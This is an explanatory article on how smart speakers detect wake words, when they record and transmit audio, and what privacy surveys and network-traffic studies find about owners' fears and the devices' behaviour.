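# Always-listening smart speakers: wake words, accidental recording and privacy at home

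## How a smart speaker waits for its wake word

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones, an internet connection and a voice assistant, software that answers spoken questions and carries out spoken commands. People use them to play music, set timers, check the weather and switch lights on and off. The best known are Amazon's Echo, which runs the assistant Alexa, Google's Home and Nest speakers, and Apple's HomePod, which runs Siri. Owners don't need to press a button first, because the microphones stay on and a small program on the device, the wake-word detector, checks incoming sound for a set word or phrase such as "Alexa", "Hey Google" or "Hey Siri". The companies design their speakers to send speech to company servers only after that wake word.

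A smart speaker puts a live microphone in rooms where people talk freely, and the wake word is the main safeguard against sending household conversation to a company's computers. Critics and makers disagree about whether that safeguard is enough, and much of their disagreement is about what the device does with sound in the seconds just before and after the word.

### From the first Echo to the assistants of 2026

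Amazon released the first Echo in 2014. Google followed with the Home in 2016 and Apple with the HomePod in 2018, according to a Taiwanese news report, *皮尤調查：美國近三成成年人擁智慧音箱 蘋果谷歌皆投入* (何, 2026). Ownership spread quickly in the later 2010s as cheap models appeared, then slowed as fewer likely buyers remained. Growth may stay slow. S&P Global forecasts that shipments will barely grow through 2030, according to *Smart Speaker Growth Flattens as Apple and AI Push Ahead* (Coats, 2026).

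The assistants have changed more than the speakers they run on. Amazon's newest assistant, Alexa+, holds longer and looser conversations than the original Alexa. Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home in the United States at the end of October 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Rolls Out Early Access To Gemini For Home Voice Assistant* (2025). By August 2026, Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* listed twenty countries with early access. A household that switches to Gemini for Home cannot switch back. The new assistant runs on every speaker Google has made since 2016 (Google, 2025), so a ten-year-old speaker may now run it.

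Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) gives the soundest recent count of owners, 35 percent of US adults, from a survey that February. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), a slightly earlier survey of 2,050 people aged 12 and over, found 39 percent, or about 112 million people, up from 7 percent in 2017, but half of its respondents did not come from a random sample. Both surveys count people rather than homes. The market research firm Parks Associates, as reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), found that half of US homes with internet access own a smart speaker or a smart display, the version with a screen. That count leaves out homes without internet, which pushes the share up. A fair reading is that between a third and a half of American homes have a smart speaker, and many of those homes have more than one.

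### Listening, recording and transmitting

Arguments about smart speakers often confuse listening, recording and transmitting. A speaker is listening when a program on the device analyses sound that the device then overwrites. Sound is recorded when somebody keeps it, on the device or on a server, and transmitted when it leaves the home. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played television dialogue to seven speakers and looked for a separate trace of each stage. A lit indicator showed that the speaker was interpreting what it had classed as a command, network traffic showed that it was sending audio, and an entry in the owner's online history showed that the company had stored some of it.

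Until it detects its wake word, a speaker that works as its maker intends only listens. It then sends audio to the company, which may record it. The device has no way of recognizing the wake word other than its detector, so if the detector mistakes another sound for "Alexa", the speaker starts sending audio and the company may record it, just as they would after the real word.

Companies and their critics use "listening" and "recording" differently. In a letter to two US senators, Amazon (2018) denied that the Echo is "always listening" and called it "always available", but the same answer described software that continuously analyses sound for the wake word, which is listening by the definition above. Researchers' usage also varies. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) write in one place that a speaker starts to record only once it detects the wake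 word and in another that smart speakers continuously record their surroundings. Both statements are true, because the second refers to the device's short-term memory.

By default, Google receives the audio of a request but does not save it on its servers. A device can also save audio without transmitting it. Google's *Your data stays private while Assistant's activation technologies improve* explains that an optional setting lets a device keep short pieces of audio from moments when the assistant activated or nearly did, so that the company can improve its detector.

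### One second of sound

When somebody across the kitchen says "pass the salt", the speaker's microphones turn the sound into numbers. In its *Wake Word Verification Requirements*, Amazon requires other manufacturers who build Alexa into their products to use a format with 16,000 measurements a second, which takes up 32,000 bytes for each second of speech.

Those numbers go into the buffer, a section of memory where the newest sound continually replaces the oldest. On an Echo, the buffer sits only in RAM, the working memory, and Amazon told the senators that the device never writes audio to its permanent storage. Amazon called the buffer "short" in the letter without giving a length, while Google describes snippets of a few seconds.

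The wake-word detector continually reads the buffer while another process writes to it. Amazon (2019) explained in a second letter that the detector looks for acoustic patterns that match the wake word, and that nothing transcribes the buffer. Apple has published the most detailed account of this matching, for a system used in the HomePod as well as its phones and watches. A small neural network takes the sound in very short slices and estimates which of 23 categories each slice belongs to. Twenty-one of these are parts of the seven speech sounds in the trigger phrases, three per sound, and the other two are silence and background. A second calculation combines the estimates from many slices into a single score for how well the sound fits the phrase. Apple wrote in an earlier article that Siri wakes up if the score is high enough.

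Schönherr and colleagues broke into a first-generation Echo running software from October 2019 and found the thresholds its detector used. The detector gave each candidate a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.57 counted as the wake word. A score from 0.1 up to 0.57 counted as a near miss, which left the light off and sent nothing to Amazon. "Pass the salt" would presumably score close to 0, and newer audio would replace it in the buffer within seconds. The exact values have probably changed since, because Amazon updates the detector regularly.

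All this happens on the device because sending every sound in the home to a server would be too invasive, as Schönherr and colleagues note, and because a local detector responds faster. Amazon also told the senators that processing speech not meant for Alexa is costly and brings the company no value. But a detector on the device has to be small, so it makes mistakes that a larger one would not. The one for the wake word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes on the Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined, and detection still used about half of the processor's time.

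Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018) gives the example "Alexa, what is the weather in Menlo Park?" When somebody says this, the score crosses the threshold, the light turns blue, and the Echo opens an encrypted connection and starts to stream audio. It also uses its microphones to favour sound from the direction of the person talking and suppress the rest, a technique called beamforming. On the older round models, the palest part of the blue ring points towards the voice. On the 2025 speakers, two pulsing blue lights at the sides of the ring mean Alexa is listening, and a light travelling from the bottom of the ring to the top means it is processing the request, according to Amazon's *Light Indicators for Alexa+ on Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio*. Owners can add a tone that plays whenever the Echo streams audio.

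The light matters because it is the only part of the process that a person in the room can see. Schönherr and colleagues decrypted the Echo's traffic and confirmed that the device sent microphone sound only while the light was on. Traffic patterns suggested the same of the other brands' speakers, except one from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which appeared to upload near misses with its light off so that the server could overrule the detector. The test is six years old and covered eleven speakers, but it is independent, while most information about the inside of these devices comes from the companies.

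### Why the recording starts early

The stream begins slightly before the wake word. Amazon requires half a second of earlier sound, which it calls pre-roll, so that the speech recogniser can calibrate itself to the room's background noise. The device can supply this sound only because the buffer still holds it. Schönherr and colleagues measured about the same amount on the Echo, and Amazon still tells customers in *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* that the stream includes "a fraction of a second" from before the wake word. Google's recordings may start earlier, as Google allows for "a few seconds before the activation" to catch the entire request.

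The television dialogue that Dubois and colleagues played averaged 131 words a minute, pauses included. At that pace, an Amazon recording that begins half a second early captures about one extra word, and a Google recording that begins three seconds early captures six or seven. The early start will therefore seldom reveal what people were talking about on an Amazon speaker, but it sometimes could on a Google one.

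### What the servers do

Amazon's servers first check the audio again for the wake word, using larger models than the Echo could run. Amazon introduced this step, called cloud verification, in May 2017, and by 2020 Schönherr and colleagues had found that Apple, Google and Microsoft used it too. If the servers do not find the wake word, Amazon stops processing the audio and signals the device to stop sending it, and the light goes out. The whole exchange took one to two seconds on the Echo that the researchers studied.

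The second check, in the cloud, limits how much audio a false wake sends out of the home, but only the detector on the device can prevent the upload altogether. By the time the servers reject a false wake, the Echo has already uploaded at least one or two seconds of sound, counting the half second of pre-roll and the time it takes to say a word. If the servers also mistake the sound for the wake word, the upload can easily run to ten seconds or more.

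Apple has since moved the second check onto the device, on hardware recent enough to run full speech recognition itself. A deliberately lenient first detector passes on anything that might be the wake phrase, a larger model scores that short piece again, and a further system examines everything the person said and can still reject what the first two accepted. This design can reject a false wake at the second check, before any audio leaves the device.

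After the servers confirm the wake word, speech recognition software produces several possible transcripts, gives each a confidence score, and picks the most likely one. In Amazon's example, one of the candidates is "watt is the whether in men lo park". A second program then identifies the request as one for a weather report, along with the town and day, and sends it to a service that can supply the report. If an outside company runs that service, the company receives the content of the request but not the voice recording.

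The servers also have to work out when the person has stopped talking. An Echo keeps streaming audio until Amazon's servers tell it to stop. Amazon says its system continually tries to detect the end of the request and closes the stream as soon as it does. Background conversation makes this harder because it fills the pauses that would mark the end of a request. The stream can also reopen without a new wake word, when Alexa asks a question such as "Timer for how long?" or during the follow-up window that Alexa+ turns on for compatible devices.

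The answer comes back as an audio file, the speaker plays it, and the light goes off. The device returns to reading its buffer.

The three companies differ in what they keep on their servers after a request. Amazon keeps the recording and a transcript, which the owner can review, delete, or set to delete automatically after 3 or 18 months. If the owner chooses not to save recordings, Amazon deletes the audio once it has processed the request and keeps the transcript for 30 days after the last exchange in that conversation. Apple does not store the audio unless the user opts in, but it may keep transcripts for up to two years under a random identifier, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Google does not save audio by default, but it may still keep a written history of requests in the user's account, depending on the settings.

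### False wakes and missed wakes

A detector that works by score and threshold can activate when nobody said the wake word (a false wake) or fail to respond when somebody did (a missed wake). Amazon lists "Alex", "Alexis" and "election" among the words that can set off an Alexa device, and Apple gives "seriously" and "cereal" for Siri. The companies use these terms slightly differently. In its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Amazon also counts activations caused by somebody saying "Alexa" on the radio or television as false wakes, although a person did say the word.

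Lowering the threshold helps the detector catch more wake words that are mumbled, distant or partly masked by noise, but it also causes more false wakes from similar sounds. Raising it reduces false wakes, but more people have to repeat themselves.

The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues opened lowered its threshold for detecting the wake word from 0.57 to 0.43 while it was playing music or handling a call, presumably because a voice is harder to pick out over the speaker's own sound. A phrase that fell just short of the threshold in a quiet room could therefore trigger a recording during a song. The device also held a list of about 50 acoustic fingerprints, mostly of advertisements for Amazon's own products, and checked sound against it before streaming so that a commercial containing "Alexa" would not wake viewers' speakers.

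Owners can make a Google speaker more or less sensitive to "Hey Google" in the Google Home app, but these adjustments don't eliminate errors. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, the worst case was 0.95 false wakes per hour of television dialogue.

Voice profiles, which let an assistant tell members of a household apart, do little to limit who can wake a smart speaker. Apple uses them on phones to ignore everyone but the owner. Schönherr and colleagues found that on smart speakers a profile personalises the answers but does not affect whether the device wakes, because makers want visitors to be able to use it. Anyone within range can therefore start a recording, deliberately or by accident.

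### The mute button

Every Echo has a button that cuts the power to its microphones and turns on a red light. Amazon wired its 2018 models so that power can reach either the light or the microphones but never both. Neither software nor a spoken command can turn the microphones on again, and they stay off if somebody unplugs the speaker and plugs it back in. On models with a screen, the button also turns off the camera.

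Muting is the only control that stops the first of the three activities. Deleting recordings, or choosing not to save them, changes what the company keeps, but the microphones still feed the buffer. Muting also removes the speaker's convenience, because a muted speaker cannot respond to its wake word until someone walks over and presses the button again.

Google's speakers have a microphone switch, which is on the back of the models Google describes. Google's help page says the switch pauses the processing of audio snippets, but doesn't explain how it is wired. HomePod owners can say "Hey Siri, stop listening" or change a setting in an app, after which Siri responds only to a touch on the top of the speaker, according to Apple's *HomePod privacy and security*. Because this is a software setting, the owner has to trust the same software that does the listening.

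## The case against a microphone that is always on

Critics of smart speakers think no company should ask people to trust it with an always-on microphone in their homes. People say things in their kitchens and bedrooms that they would not say at work, because they can see who is in the room and assume that nobody else hears. With a smart speaker in the room, that assumption is true only if software they cannot inspect works as its maker promises.

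Owners have to trust a smart speaker's microphone all day, though they use it only briefly. For *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. The speakers had a median age of 14 months, and the median owner had 1,850 stored requests, or about four a day. Even if each request took ten seconds, a household would talk to its speaker for less than a minute a day, and the microphone would be on for the rest of the day.

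For *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub interviewed people who had considered buying a smart speaker and decided against it. Those who refused on privacy grounds said they had a right to privacy at home even if they had nothing to hide. Most of them took little comfort from terms of service, since a company can change its terms at any time, and one said, "You basically have to take the company at their word."

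One objection to an always-on microphone is that a household has no practical way to confirm that a speaker works as its maker describes, even if it does. Schönherr and colleagues checked an Echo independently, but they had to break into the device and decrypt its traffic, and Amazon has kept updating the software since.

### How common each fear is

People who worry about privacy and smart speakers may have different concerns. Some think the speaker eavesdrops constantly, while others think it records by accident. Some worry about strangers hearing the recordings, or about advertisers, hackers or the police. Others worry on behalf of children and guests, who did not choose the device.

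The longest series of figures comes from a survey by Edison Research and National Public Media, a company that sells sponsorship for US public radio. The latest round used here is National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022* (2022). Pew Research Center's *5 things to know about Americans and their smart speakers* draws on a June 2019 survey of around 4,300 people, a sample size given in *Smart Speaker Owners Are Uncertain If Personalization Is Worth Sharing Data* (2019). The technology magazine PCMag surveyed 2,075 US consumers between 2018 and 2022, judging by the fact that Facebook still sold its Portal smart speaker at the time.

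Malkin and colleagues wrote a browser extension that fetched each owner's stored recordings and played up to five of them, picked at random. Owners judged whether particular uses of each recording would be acceptable, so the figures on employees and advertising below are shares of recordings, not of people.

| Fear | Finding | Who answered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant listening | 47 percent are bothered that the speaker is always listening | US owners, 2022 | National Public Media |
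| Secret listening | 68 percent believe smart home devices listen when people are unaware and share the data | 2,075 US consumers | PCMag |
| Accidental recording | False wakes were a frequent cause among the 28 percent who had ever had a privacy concern | 116 US owners, 2019 | Malkin and colleagues |
| Strangers listening | Unacceptable for 31 percent of recordings, against 15 percent if a computer does the checking | 116 US owners, 2019 | Malkin and colleagues |
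| Advertising | Unacceptable for 49 percent of recordings if the maker advertises, 65 percent if other companies do | 116 US owners, 2019 | Malkin and colleagues |
| Hackers | 52 percent worry that hackers could use the speaker to reach their home or personal information | US owners, 2022 | National Public Media |
| Government | 43 percent worry that the government could listen to private conversations | US owners, 2022 | National Public Media |
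| Police | 49 percent call it unacceptable for makers to share recordings with investigators, 25 percent acceptable | US adults, 2019 | Pew Research Center |
| Children | 16 of 103 would want a filter to screen out recordings of children | US owners, 2019 | Malkin and colleagues |
| Guests | 6 of 103 would want a filter to screen out recordings of guests | US owners, 2019 | Malkin and colleagues |

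The two low numbers at the bottom come from an open question, where owners had to bring up children or guests unprompted. The higher ones mostly come from statements that respondents only had to agree with. Pew found 54 percent of owners very or somewhat concerned about how much personal data their speaker collects. When Malkin and colleagues asked owners whether they had ever had a privacy concern about the device, 72 percent said no. Their sample was probably more trusting than owners in general, because taking part meant installing a stranger's browser extension. About half of owners seem to share a worry when a pollster names it, while closer to a quarter have had one on their own.

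Owners' worries about constant listening and hackers climbed quickly and then eased a little. Media Confidential (2022), a blog about the radio business, reported that the share bothered by constant listening rose from 38 percent in 2017 to 47 percent in 2022. *New Survey Findings on the Use of Smart Speakers* (Price, 2019) put that share at more than half in spring 2019, and the share worried about hackers at almost 60 percent. The fear of government listening fell from 48 to 43 percent between 2017 and 2022.

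PCMag's 68 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. Every smart speaker listens when people are unaware of it, but Schönherr and colleagues' test of the Echo does not support the view of respondents who also believed that the devices pass on what they hear.

### Who refuses and who buys

Lau and colleagues recruited 17 users and 17 non-users around the University of Michigan in the summer of 2017, with flyers that did not mention privacy. For a week, the users kept a diary of when they used the speaker, when they thought of using it but did not, and when it woke by accident. The researchers then interviewed them at home. All the non-users had considered owning a speaker, and the researchers turned away anyone whose main reason for not buying one was price.

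Nine of the non-users saw too little use for a smart speaker. The other eight refused one because of privacy concerns, which they raised unprompted. One of them suspected the companies of building in hidden backdoors. He or she had considered monitoring a speaker with a network firewall but decided that this would demand "an increased level of vigilance from me". Two trusted the companies to record only commands but feared that hackers could get in, as they had at other large firms. Several said they might reconsider if a company were honest about what it did with the data.

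The figure of eight out of 17 should not be applied to the public because of how the researchers chose their sample. The 2019 round of the Smart Audio survey covered 812 owners and 829 non-owners, according to *6 Reasons Consumers Don’t Own Smart Speakers, and Which Ones Matter*. In National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2019* (2019), 60 percent of the non-owners agreed that they did not need the technology. A fifth, about 165 people, were interested in getting a speaker. Of these, Price reported, 63 percent were holding back because of hackers and 55 percent because of constant listening. Privacy therefore seems to matter most to people who would otherwise want a speaker.

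The 17 users had bought a smart speaker for convenience or, in 11 cases, partly because they liked trying new gadgets early. Fifteen had put a speaker in the busiest part of the home, and none mentioned privacy when explaining why they put it there. Six reported accidental activations, which they found funny. When the interviewers raised privacy, many users said they had nothing to hide or were not interesting enough to spy on, and that recording everyone all the time would take too much storage and computing power.

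Lau and colleagues answer that a company could still collect everything about particular people if somebody compelled it to. In the audio format that Amazon requires of other manufacturers, a full day of sound from one room takes up about 2.8 gigabytes before compression, roughly as much as an hour of high-definition video. Cost would therefore not protect a household that somebody had singled out, though this is not evidence that anyone records this way.

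Users and non-users reached opposite conclusions about the speaker, but both judged it by their past dealings with Amazon or Google and hardly at all by the safeguards on the device. Lau and colleagues also found that users trusted the companies mainly because using a speaker required it. If so, their trust is partly a result of owning a speaker, and a poor measure of whether the companies deserve it.

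Fear alone does not distinguish smart speaker owners from non-owners very well. In Advertising Week's *For Smart Audio, Engagement Is Key*, an Edison writer reported that 58 percent of owners and 57 percent of non-owners worried about hackers. In 2022, 51 percent of non-owners gave constant listening as a reason for not having a speaker, while 47 percent of owners were bothered by it.

### What owners know and want

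Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 smart speaker owners in February 2019, shortly before the press reported that Amazon employees transcribed some recordings. At that time, Amazon and Google kept recordings until the owner deleted them. Forty-eight percent of the owners knew this, 41 percent thought the companies saved recordings only temporarily, 4 percent thought they saved none, and the rest were unsure. More than half did not know they could review their past recordings on a web page, and only 28 knew they could delete recordings there.

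When smart speaker owners were asked about specific recordings, they accepted storage for a week for 91 percent of them and for a year for 58 percent, but found permanent storage unacceptable for 47 percent. More than three quarters of owners said they would probably turn on automatic deletion if they could choose the period. Nearly two thirds wanted a fixed limit, and their median choice was 28 days.

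The companies have since moved some way towards these wishes, but an Echo owner who wants recordings kept for 28 days still has to choose between keeping them for three months and not keeping them at all.

Most owners did not consider their own recordings sensitive, and one predicted that anybody reading them would "get bored to death". Some were more concerned about other people's voices. Of the 52 owners who wanted to delete at least one recording they heard, seven gave a child's voice as a reason and four gave a guest's. The numbers are small, but these comments were among the strongest in the survey. One parent was "kind of shocked" to hear a son's voice. Another owner objected to storing children's voices because "they are too young to understand or consent to that".

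Some owners were probably also wrong about who else could listen to their recordings. Seventy-two percent believed that nobody else in the household had access, yet many of them said that others at home had the speaker's app installed or linked. Malkin and colleagues estimated that up to 28 percent may have been mistaken.

### A conversation at the dinner table

Malkin and colleagues use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to explain why somebody might not mind a recording of their own voice but object to one of a visitor asking the same question. The theory holds that every setting has its own norms about how information should travel, and that a flow of information breaches privacy when it breaks those norms. Whether the information is secret matters little. Patients tell doctors intimate things, and a doctor may pass them on to a specialist, but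 passing them to the patient's employer would be a breach.

The theory describes a flow of information by who it is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and the terms on which it is shared (which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle). Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a breach, even if the words stay the same.

Suppose a woman tells her husband and her brother over dinner that her mother is showing signs of dementia. They may discuss this medical information among themselves, as families usually do, but nobody writes it down and the details fade. Now suppose that the speaker on the counter mistakes a word for "Alexa" and streams the next ten seconds to a company. Under its service agreement, the company may keep a recording and a transcript in the account of whoever set up the speaker. The mother is not in the room and has not agreed to any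 of this. On this theory, sending the recording breaches the family's privacy even if no employee ever plays it and no harm results.

If the woman says "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes" at the same table, the words go to the same company over the same connection, but she expects them to. Having nothing to hide is therefore a weak defence of the first recording, because what matters is where the words went, however dull they were. The survey answers fit the theory quite well. Owners were about twice as likely to find it unacceptable for a person to check their recordings as for a computer to do so, and likelier still to object when the purpose was advertising.

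Norms differ between homes, so a speaker that is harmless in one can be intrusive in another. For *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025), Alorini, Wu and colleagues gave 16 speaker users in Saudi Arabia diaries and maps of their homes to fill in, then interviewed them in August and September 2024. Many thought a bedroom too intimate for a speaker, while others put theirs there to keep it away from visitors. One man recalled that a female guest had felt uncomfortable near a device with a camera.

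Contextual integrity supports only part of the critics' case. Until the speaker wakes, the sound in its buffer reaches nobody and disappears within seconds, so under the theory no information has left the dinner table. A manufacturer could accept the theory in full and reply that the wake word exists to prevent the breach it describes. The theory gives critics strong grounds to object to false wakes, but much weaker grounds to object to a microphone that is only waiting for its wake word. To object to the waiting microphone, they have to argue from what the people at the table are able to know.

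### What the default does to trust

People who hold down a button to talk know when the microphone is on because they turned it on. With an always-on microphone, they lose that knowledge. An Echo shows no light while it waits for its wake word, so a speaker working as designed looks the same as one that is secretly recording. *Convenience vs. Control* (Campbell, De Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 26 Canadians aged 16 to 24, one of whom asked how anybody could know "that they're not still recording you".

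Muting the speaker does not settle the doubt, because its silence does not show that it has stopped listening. One of Lau and colleagues' users had muted his and still saw "no real evidence that it stopped". Nine of the 17 users said their first instinct would be to unplug the speaker. One explained that unplugging felt safer "because I understand how electricity works", whereas the button might be doing anything. One of the young Canadians had an Alexa with a mute button and was "not really sure if it's still listening to me". For *Blackout and Obfuscator* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Linden and colleagues visited 24 American households, where some people found the button inconvenient and sometimes did not trust it.

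Amazon answers this objection with wiring that cuts power to the microphones whenever the red light is on. This is a good design, and it would probably convince an engineer who opened the case that the microphones were off. Most owners will not open the case, so they have to trust Amazon's description of the wiring.

An owner who wants to be certain that the speaker isn't listening has to mute the microphone and give up hands-free use. Four of the 17 users in Lau and colleagues' study complained about this, and one said that walking over to press a button "kind of defeats the purpose". Eleven of the 17 knew about the mute button and two had used it, one of them to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Others thought it silenced the loudspeaker, as it would on a television remote, or believed they could mute the microphone by voice.

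Critics of the always-on default tend to pass over its convenience. Lau and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 12 people tried a voice assistant that worked only after they pressed a button. The button limited when the microphone was on, but the participants felt that it took away the convenience of talking to the device. People who have their hands full or cannot easily reach a button would lose more than convenience.

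### What the newer studies add

In 2025 and 2026, researchers recorded mostly the same fears that Lau and colleagues heard in 2017, although the companies had added a lot to their privacy settings in the meantime. People feared that the device never stops listening, that recordings are kept for an unknown time and that the mute button may do nothing. The young Canadians had not read the privacy policies and doubted that anybody did.

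The steps people say they take in response to these fears have changed more. None of Lau and colleagues' users recorded an attempt to protect their privacy in a week of diaries. In the 2019 survey, 19 percent of owners had taken some step to do so. Alorini and colleagues' participants commonly muted or unplugged their speakers, avoided sensitive subjects near them or moved them to another room. Part of the contrast comes from the method, since the Saudi study asked specifically about protective behaviour, and its participants also lived in a different country. About half of them had looked at their logs or settings. One of the others complained of "too many choices".

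Suspicion about advertising has also become more concrete. In 2017, two of the American users said they had seen no sign of advertisements based on what they said to the speaker. In the Canadian groups, a participant saw rackets on Facebook's marketplace about an hour after a conversation and took this as evidence that something had listened. Campbell and colleagues did not test the claim. They treat it as a belief that affects behaviour, and an anecdote of this kind cannot show more than that.

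Campbell and Shrestha (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, followed the focus groups with a survey of 469 Canadians in the same age range, using a scale from 1 to 5. Worry about risk averaged 3.61. A combined measure of trust in the companies and understanding of their data practices averaged 2.52, the lowest of the five measures. Confidence in managing their own privacy averaged 2.97, close to the midpoint, and was the best predictor of whether people deleted recordings, refused features or checked permissions. Trust and understanding were linked to protective behaviour only through this confidence, meaning that young people who understand the system protect themselves if they also feel able to work the controls.

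A single survey cannot show which of these causes which. The sample also came through schools, universities and personal networks, the questions covered assistants on phones as well as speakers, and four in ten respondents rarely used an assistant. Even so, the result fits what people said in the focus groups. One participant, when asked how confident they were about managing their privacy, answered "0%" and explained that they did not know how.

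In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 US adults, 71 percent expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Neither question was about speakers. Cord Cutters News' *Smart TVs, Streaming Sticks, and AI Assistants* describes a 2026 American survey by the website Review.org in which 47 percent said they lacked meaningful control over the data their connected devices collect. Ownership of smart speakers still grew, from a quarter of US adults in Pew's 2019 survey to 35 percent in 2026.

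### Why people buy a speaker they distrust

That growth is the obvious objection to everything above. Seven in ten owners used their smart speakers every day in 2019, according to Price, and they could have chosen not to buy one if these fears had mattered much to them.

Lau and colleagues describe what they call privacy resignation, the feeling that companies already have so much of a person's data that guarding the rest is pointless. Eleven of their 17 users said they had traded privacy for convenience or were willing to. Two of the 11 had once worked hard to protect their data but had stopped. "It was just too much to fight, and I just gave up," one of them said. The other nine were comfortable with the trade to varying degrees, though several regretted that using modern technology required it. Of the other six users, five avoided thinking about the subject, and one had never connected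 smart speakers with privacy before the interview. A participant in the Canadian focus groups sounded just as resigned about devices that are always listening: "I feel like they're going to do it, like, no matter what."

Lau and colleagues conclude that buying a speaker should not count as endorsing what the company does with the data. This seems right for the resigned users. Someone who thinks the important loss of privacy happened years ago, with email or a phone, has little reason to weigh the speaker's risks, so buying one is little evidence that they find those risks acceptable. But other people in the interviews had thought about the bargain and liked it. One called it "a trade off that's worth making", and three supported the companies' collection of voice data because it would improve the speakers. The study interviewed 17 users from one university town, so it can't show how common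 each view is among owners.

Misunderstanding weakens the objection further, because a purchase shows a preference only for the product the buyer had in mind. Nearly half of the owners in the 2019 survey were wrong about how long the company kept their voice recordings. Living with a speaker does not seem to correct such mistakes. In a student thesis, *Exploring Smart Speaker Privacy Misconceptions and Knowledge Gaps*, Scheuneman (2025) tested 155 people and found misconceptions equally common among people who had set up a speaker, others who used it, visitors and non-users. Some people may also refuse a speaker because they wrongly believe it records everything.

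Malkin and colleagues came close to testing what better-informed owners would choose. Their participants learned during the survey that the companies kept their recordings, before listening to some of them. Fifty-five percent did not want to delete any of the recordings they heard, 14 percent wanted to delete all of them, and the rest wanted to delete some. Almost a quarter said they would now take a step to protect their privacy that they had not planned before. Most of these owners would apparently have bought the speaker anyway, but a large minority would have wanted different terms.

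Even a well-informed buyer can consent only for themselves. Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021), in *Owning and sharing*, interviewed ten people who lived with a smart speaker and nine visitors to homes that had one. They point out that a speaker in a shared room also has indirect users, the residents and visitors who did not buy it.

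## The case that the wake word protects the household

Makers say that guests and children who never agreed to the speaker have nothing to agree to, because no audio leaves the room until somebody says the wake word. On this account, the speaker sends out only speech meant for the assistant.

### What the companies promise

Amazon answers "No" on its help pages to the question "Is Alexa recording all my conversations?" It says the device stores and sends no audio unless it detects the wake word or someone presses a button. Amazon has also written that Echo devices listen for the wake word "while ignoring everything else", although the detector has to score a sound before discarding it.

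Google's *Data security and privacy on devices that work with Assistant* describes a "standby mode" for its Nest speakers, in which the device neither sends nor saves sound unless it detects an activation. Google makes the same promise for Gemini for Home.

In 2019, Apple also answered "No" to the question "Is Siri always listening?", as quoted in The Loop's *Siri privacy and grading FAQ* (2019). Like Amazon's similar answer to the senators, this makes sense only as a denial that the company sends or keeps the sound. Apple's *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) calls Siri "the most private digital assistant", which nobody could test. Outsiders can test the claim, made by all three companies, that the speaker uploads no speech without an activation.

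Amazon's version begins with "by default", which allows for features that owners can add or that come with Alexa+. These include the follow-up window and, on some Echo devices, detection of smoke alarms or breaking glass.

The companies also give households ways to check and control what the speaker sends. A light shows when it is sending audio, a mute button stops it from sending any, and a history of past requests shows what it has sent. Amazon says its history helps customers understand what Alexa "is and is not recording". In 2020, Dubois and colleagues compared the histories of Amazon and Google speakers with camera footage of their lights, and the two matched for 96 to 99 percent of false wakes.

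HomePod owners had no such list to check. Apple stores no audio by default, which is better for privacy but leaves owners with nothing to play back.

The mute button is more reliable on some speakers than on others. Consumer Reports' *Measuring and Protecting Consumer IoT Privacy at Scale*, which describes later work by the same Northeastern University laboratory, warns that makers typically build the button in software, so a bug or a hack could leave the microphone on. Amazon designed its wiring to avoid that weakness. Many people cut the speaker's power instead, but then have to wait for it to restart when they want to use it again, according to *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026).

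### Testing for constant recording

A speaker that recorded in secret would presumably keep its light off and leave no entry in the history, so the most important test is its network traffic. Encryption hides what a speaker sends, but someone monitoring the home network can still see how much it sends, when, and to which address.

Dubois and colleagues left their speakers idle for a week and logged the traffic, then asked each speaker a short question, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", at least 135 times. For each model, they set a threshold halfway between the highest peak in the idle traffic and the lowest peak during a question. The Echo Dot's idle traffic peaked at about 9 kilobytes a second and its lowest peak during a question was about 15, so they counted anything above 12 as an upload.

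Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 Netflix shows at the volume of a casual conversation, twice in Boston and twice in London, for 536 hours in all. A camera filmed the speakers' lights while the router logged their traffic. The footage and the traffic logs matched for every false wake on the Google Home Mini, and for 95 and 98 percent of them on the two generations of Echo Dot. On their project page, the researchers write that they "found no evidence to support" the idea that the devices constantly record conversations.

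A limit on peak traffic could miss a steady, low-rate stream that never exceeded it. *LeakyPick* (Mitev, Pazii and colleagues, 2020) partly addresses this. It found that idle Alexa devices send a small burst of data every 20 seconds, a medium one every five minutes and a large one every ten hours, and that a sustained 23 kilobits a second is enough to tell audio from this background. A speaker streaming at that rate all day would upload about 250 megabytes, which an owner could notice on any router that lists data use by device.

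Mitev and colleagues also built a detector that a household could run on a small computer costing less than 40 dollars. It plays sounds into the room and uses a statistical test to check whether a device's network traffic changes afterwards. On eight devices with voice assistants, it recognised audio uploads with 94 percent accuracy. This partly answers the critics' complaint that owners must take the companies at their word, although the detector is a research prototype and can show only that audio probably left the house, not what the audio contained.

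Schönherr and colleagues still provide the best evidence for any single device, because they broke into an Echo and could read what it sent. Together, these studies make it very unlikely that the Amazon and Google speakers of 2019 and 2020 streamed everything they picked up.

The evidence is weaker for the HomePod. Its idle traffic peaked at 146 kilobytes a second, while one question produced as little as 7, so background traffic could easily mask an upload. The false wakes that Dubois and colleagues inferred from the HomePod's traffic barely overlapped with those recorded on camera. Schönherr and colleagues' test was more reassuring about Apple, but for Apple too it relied on traffic patterns rather than decrypted traffic.

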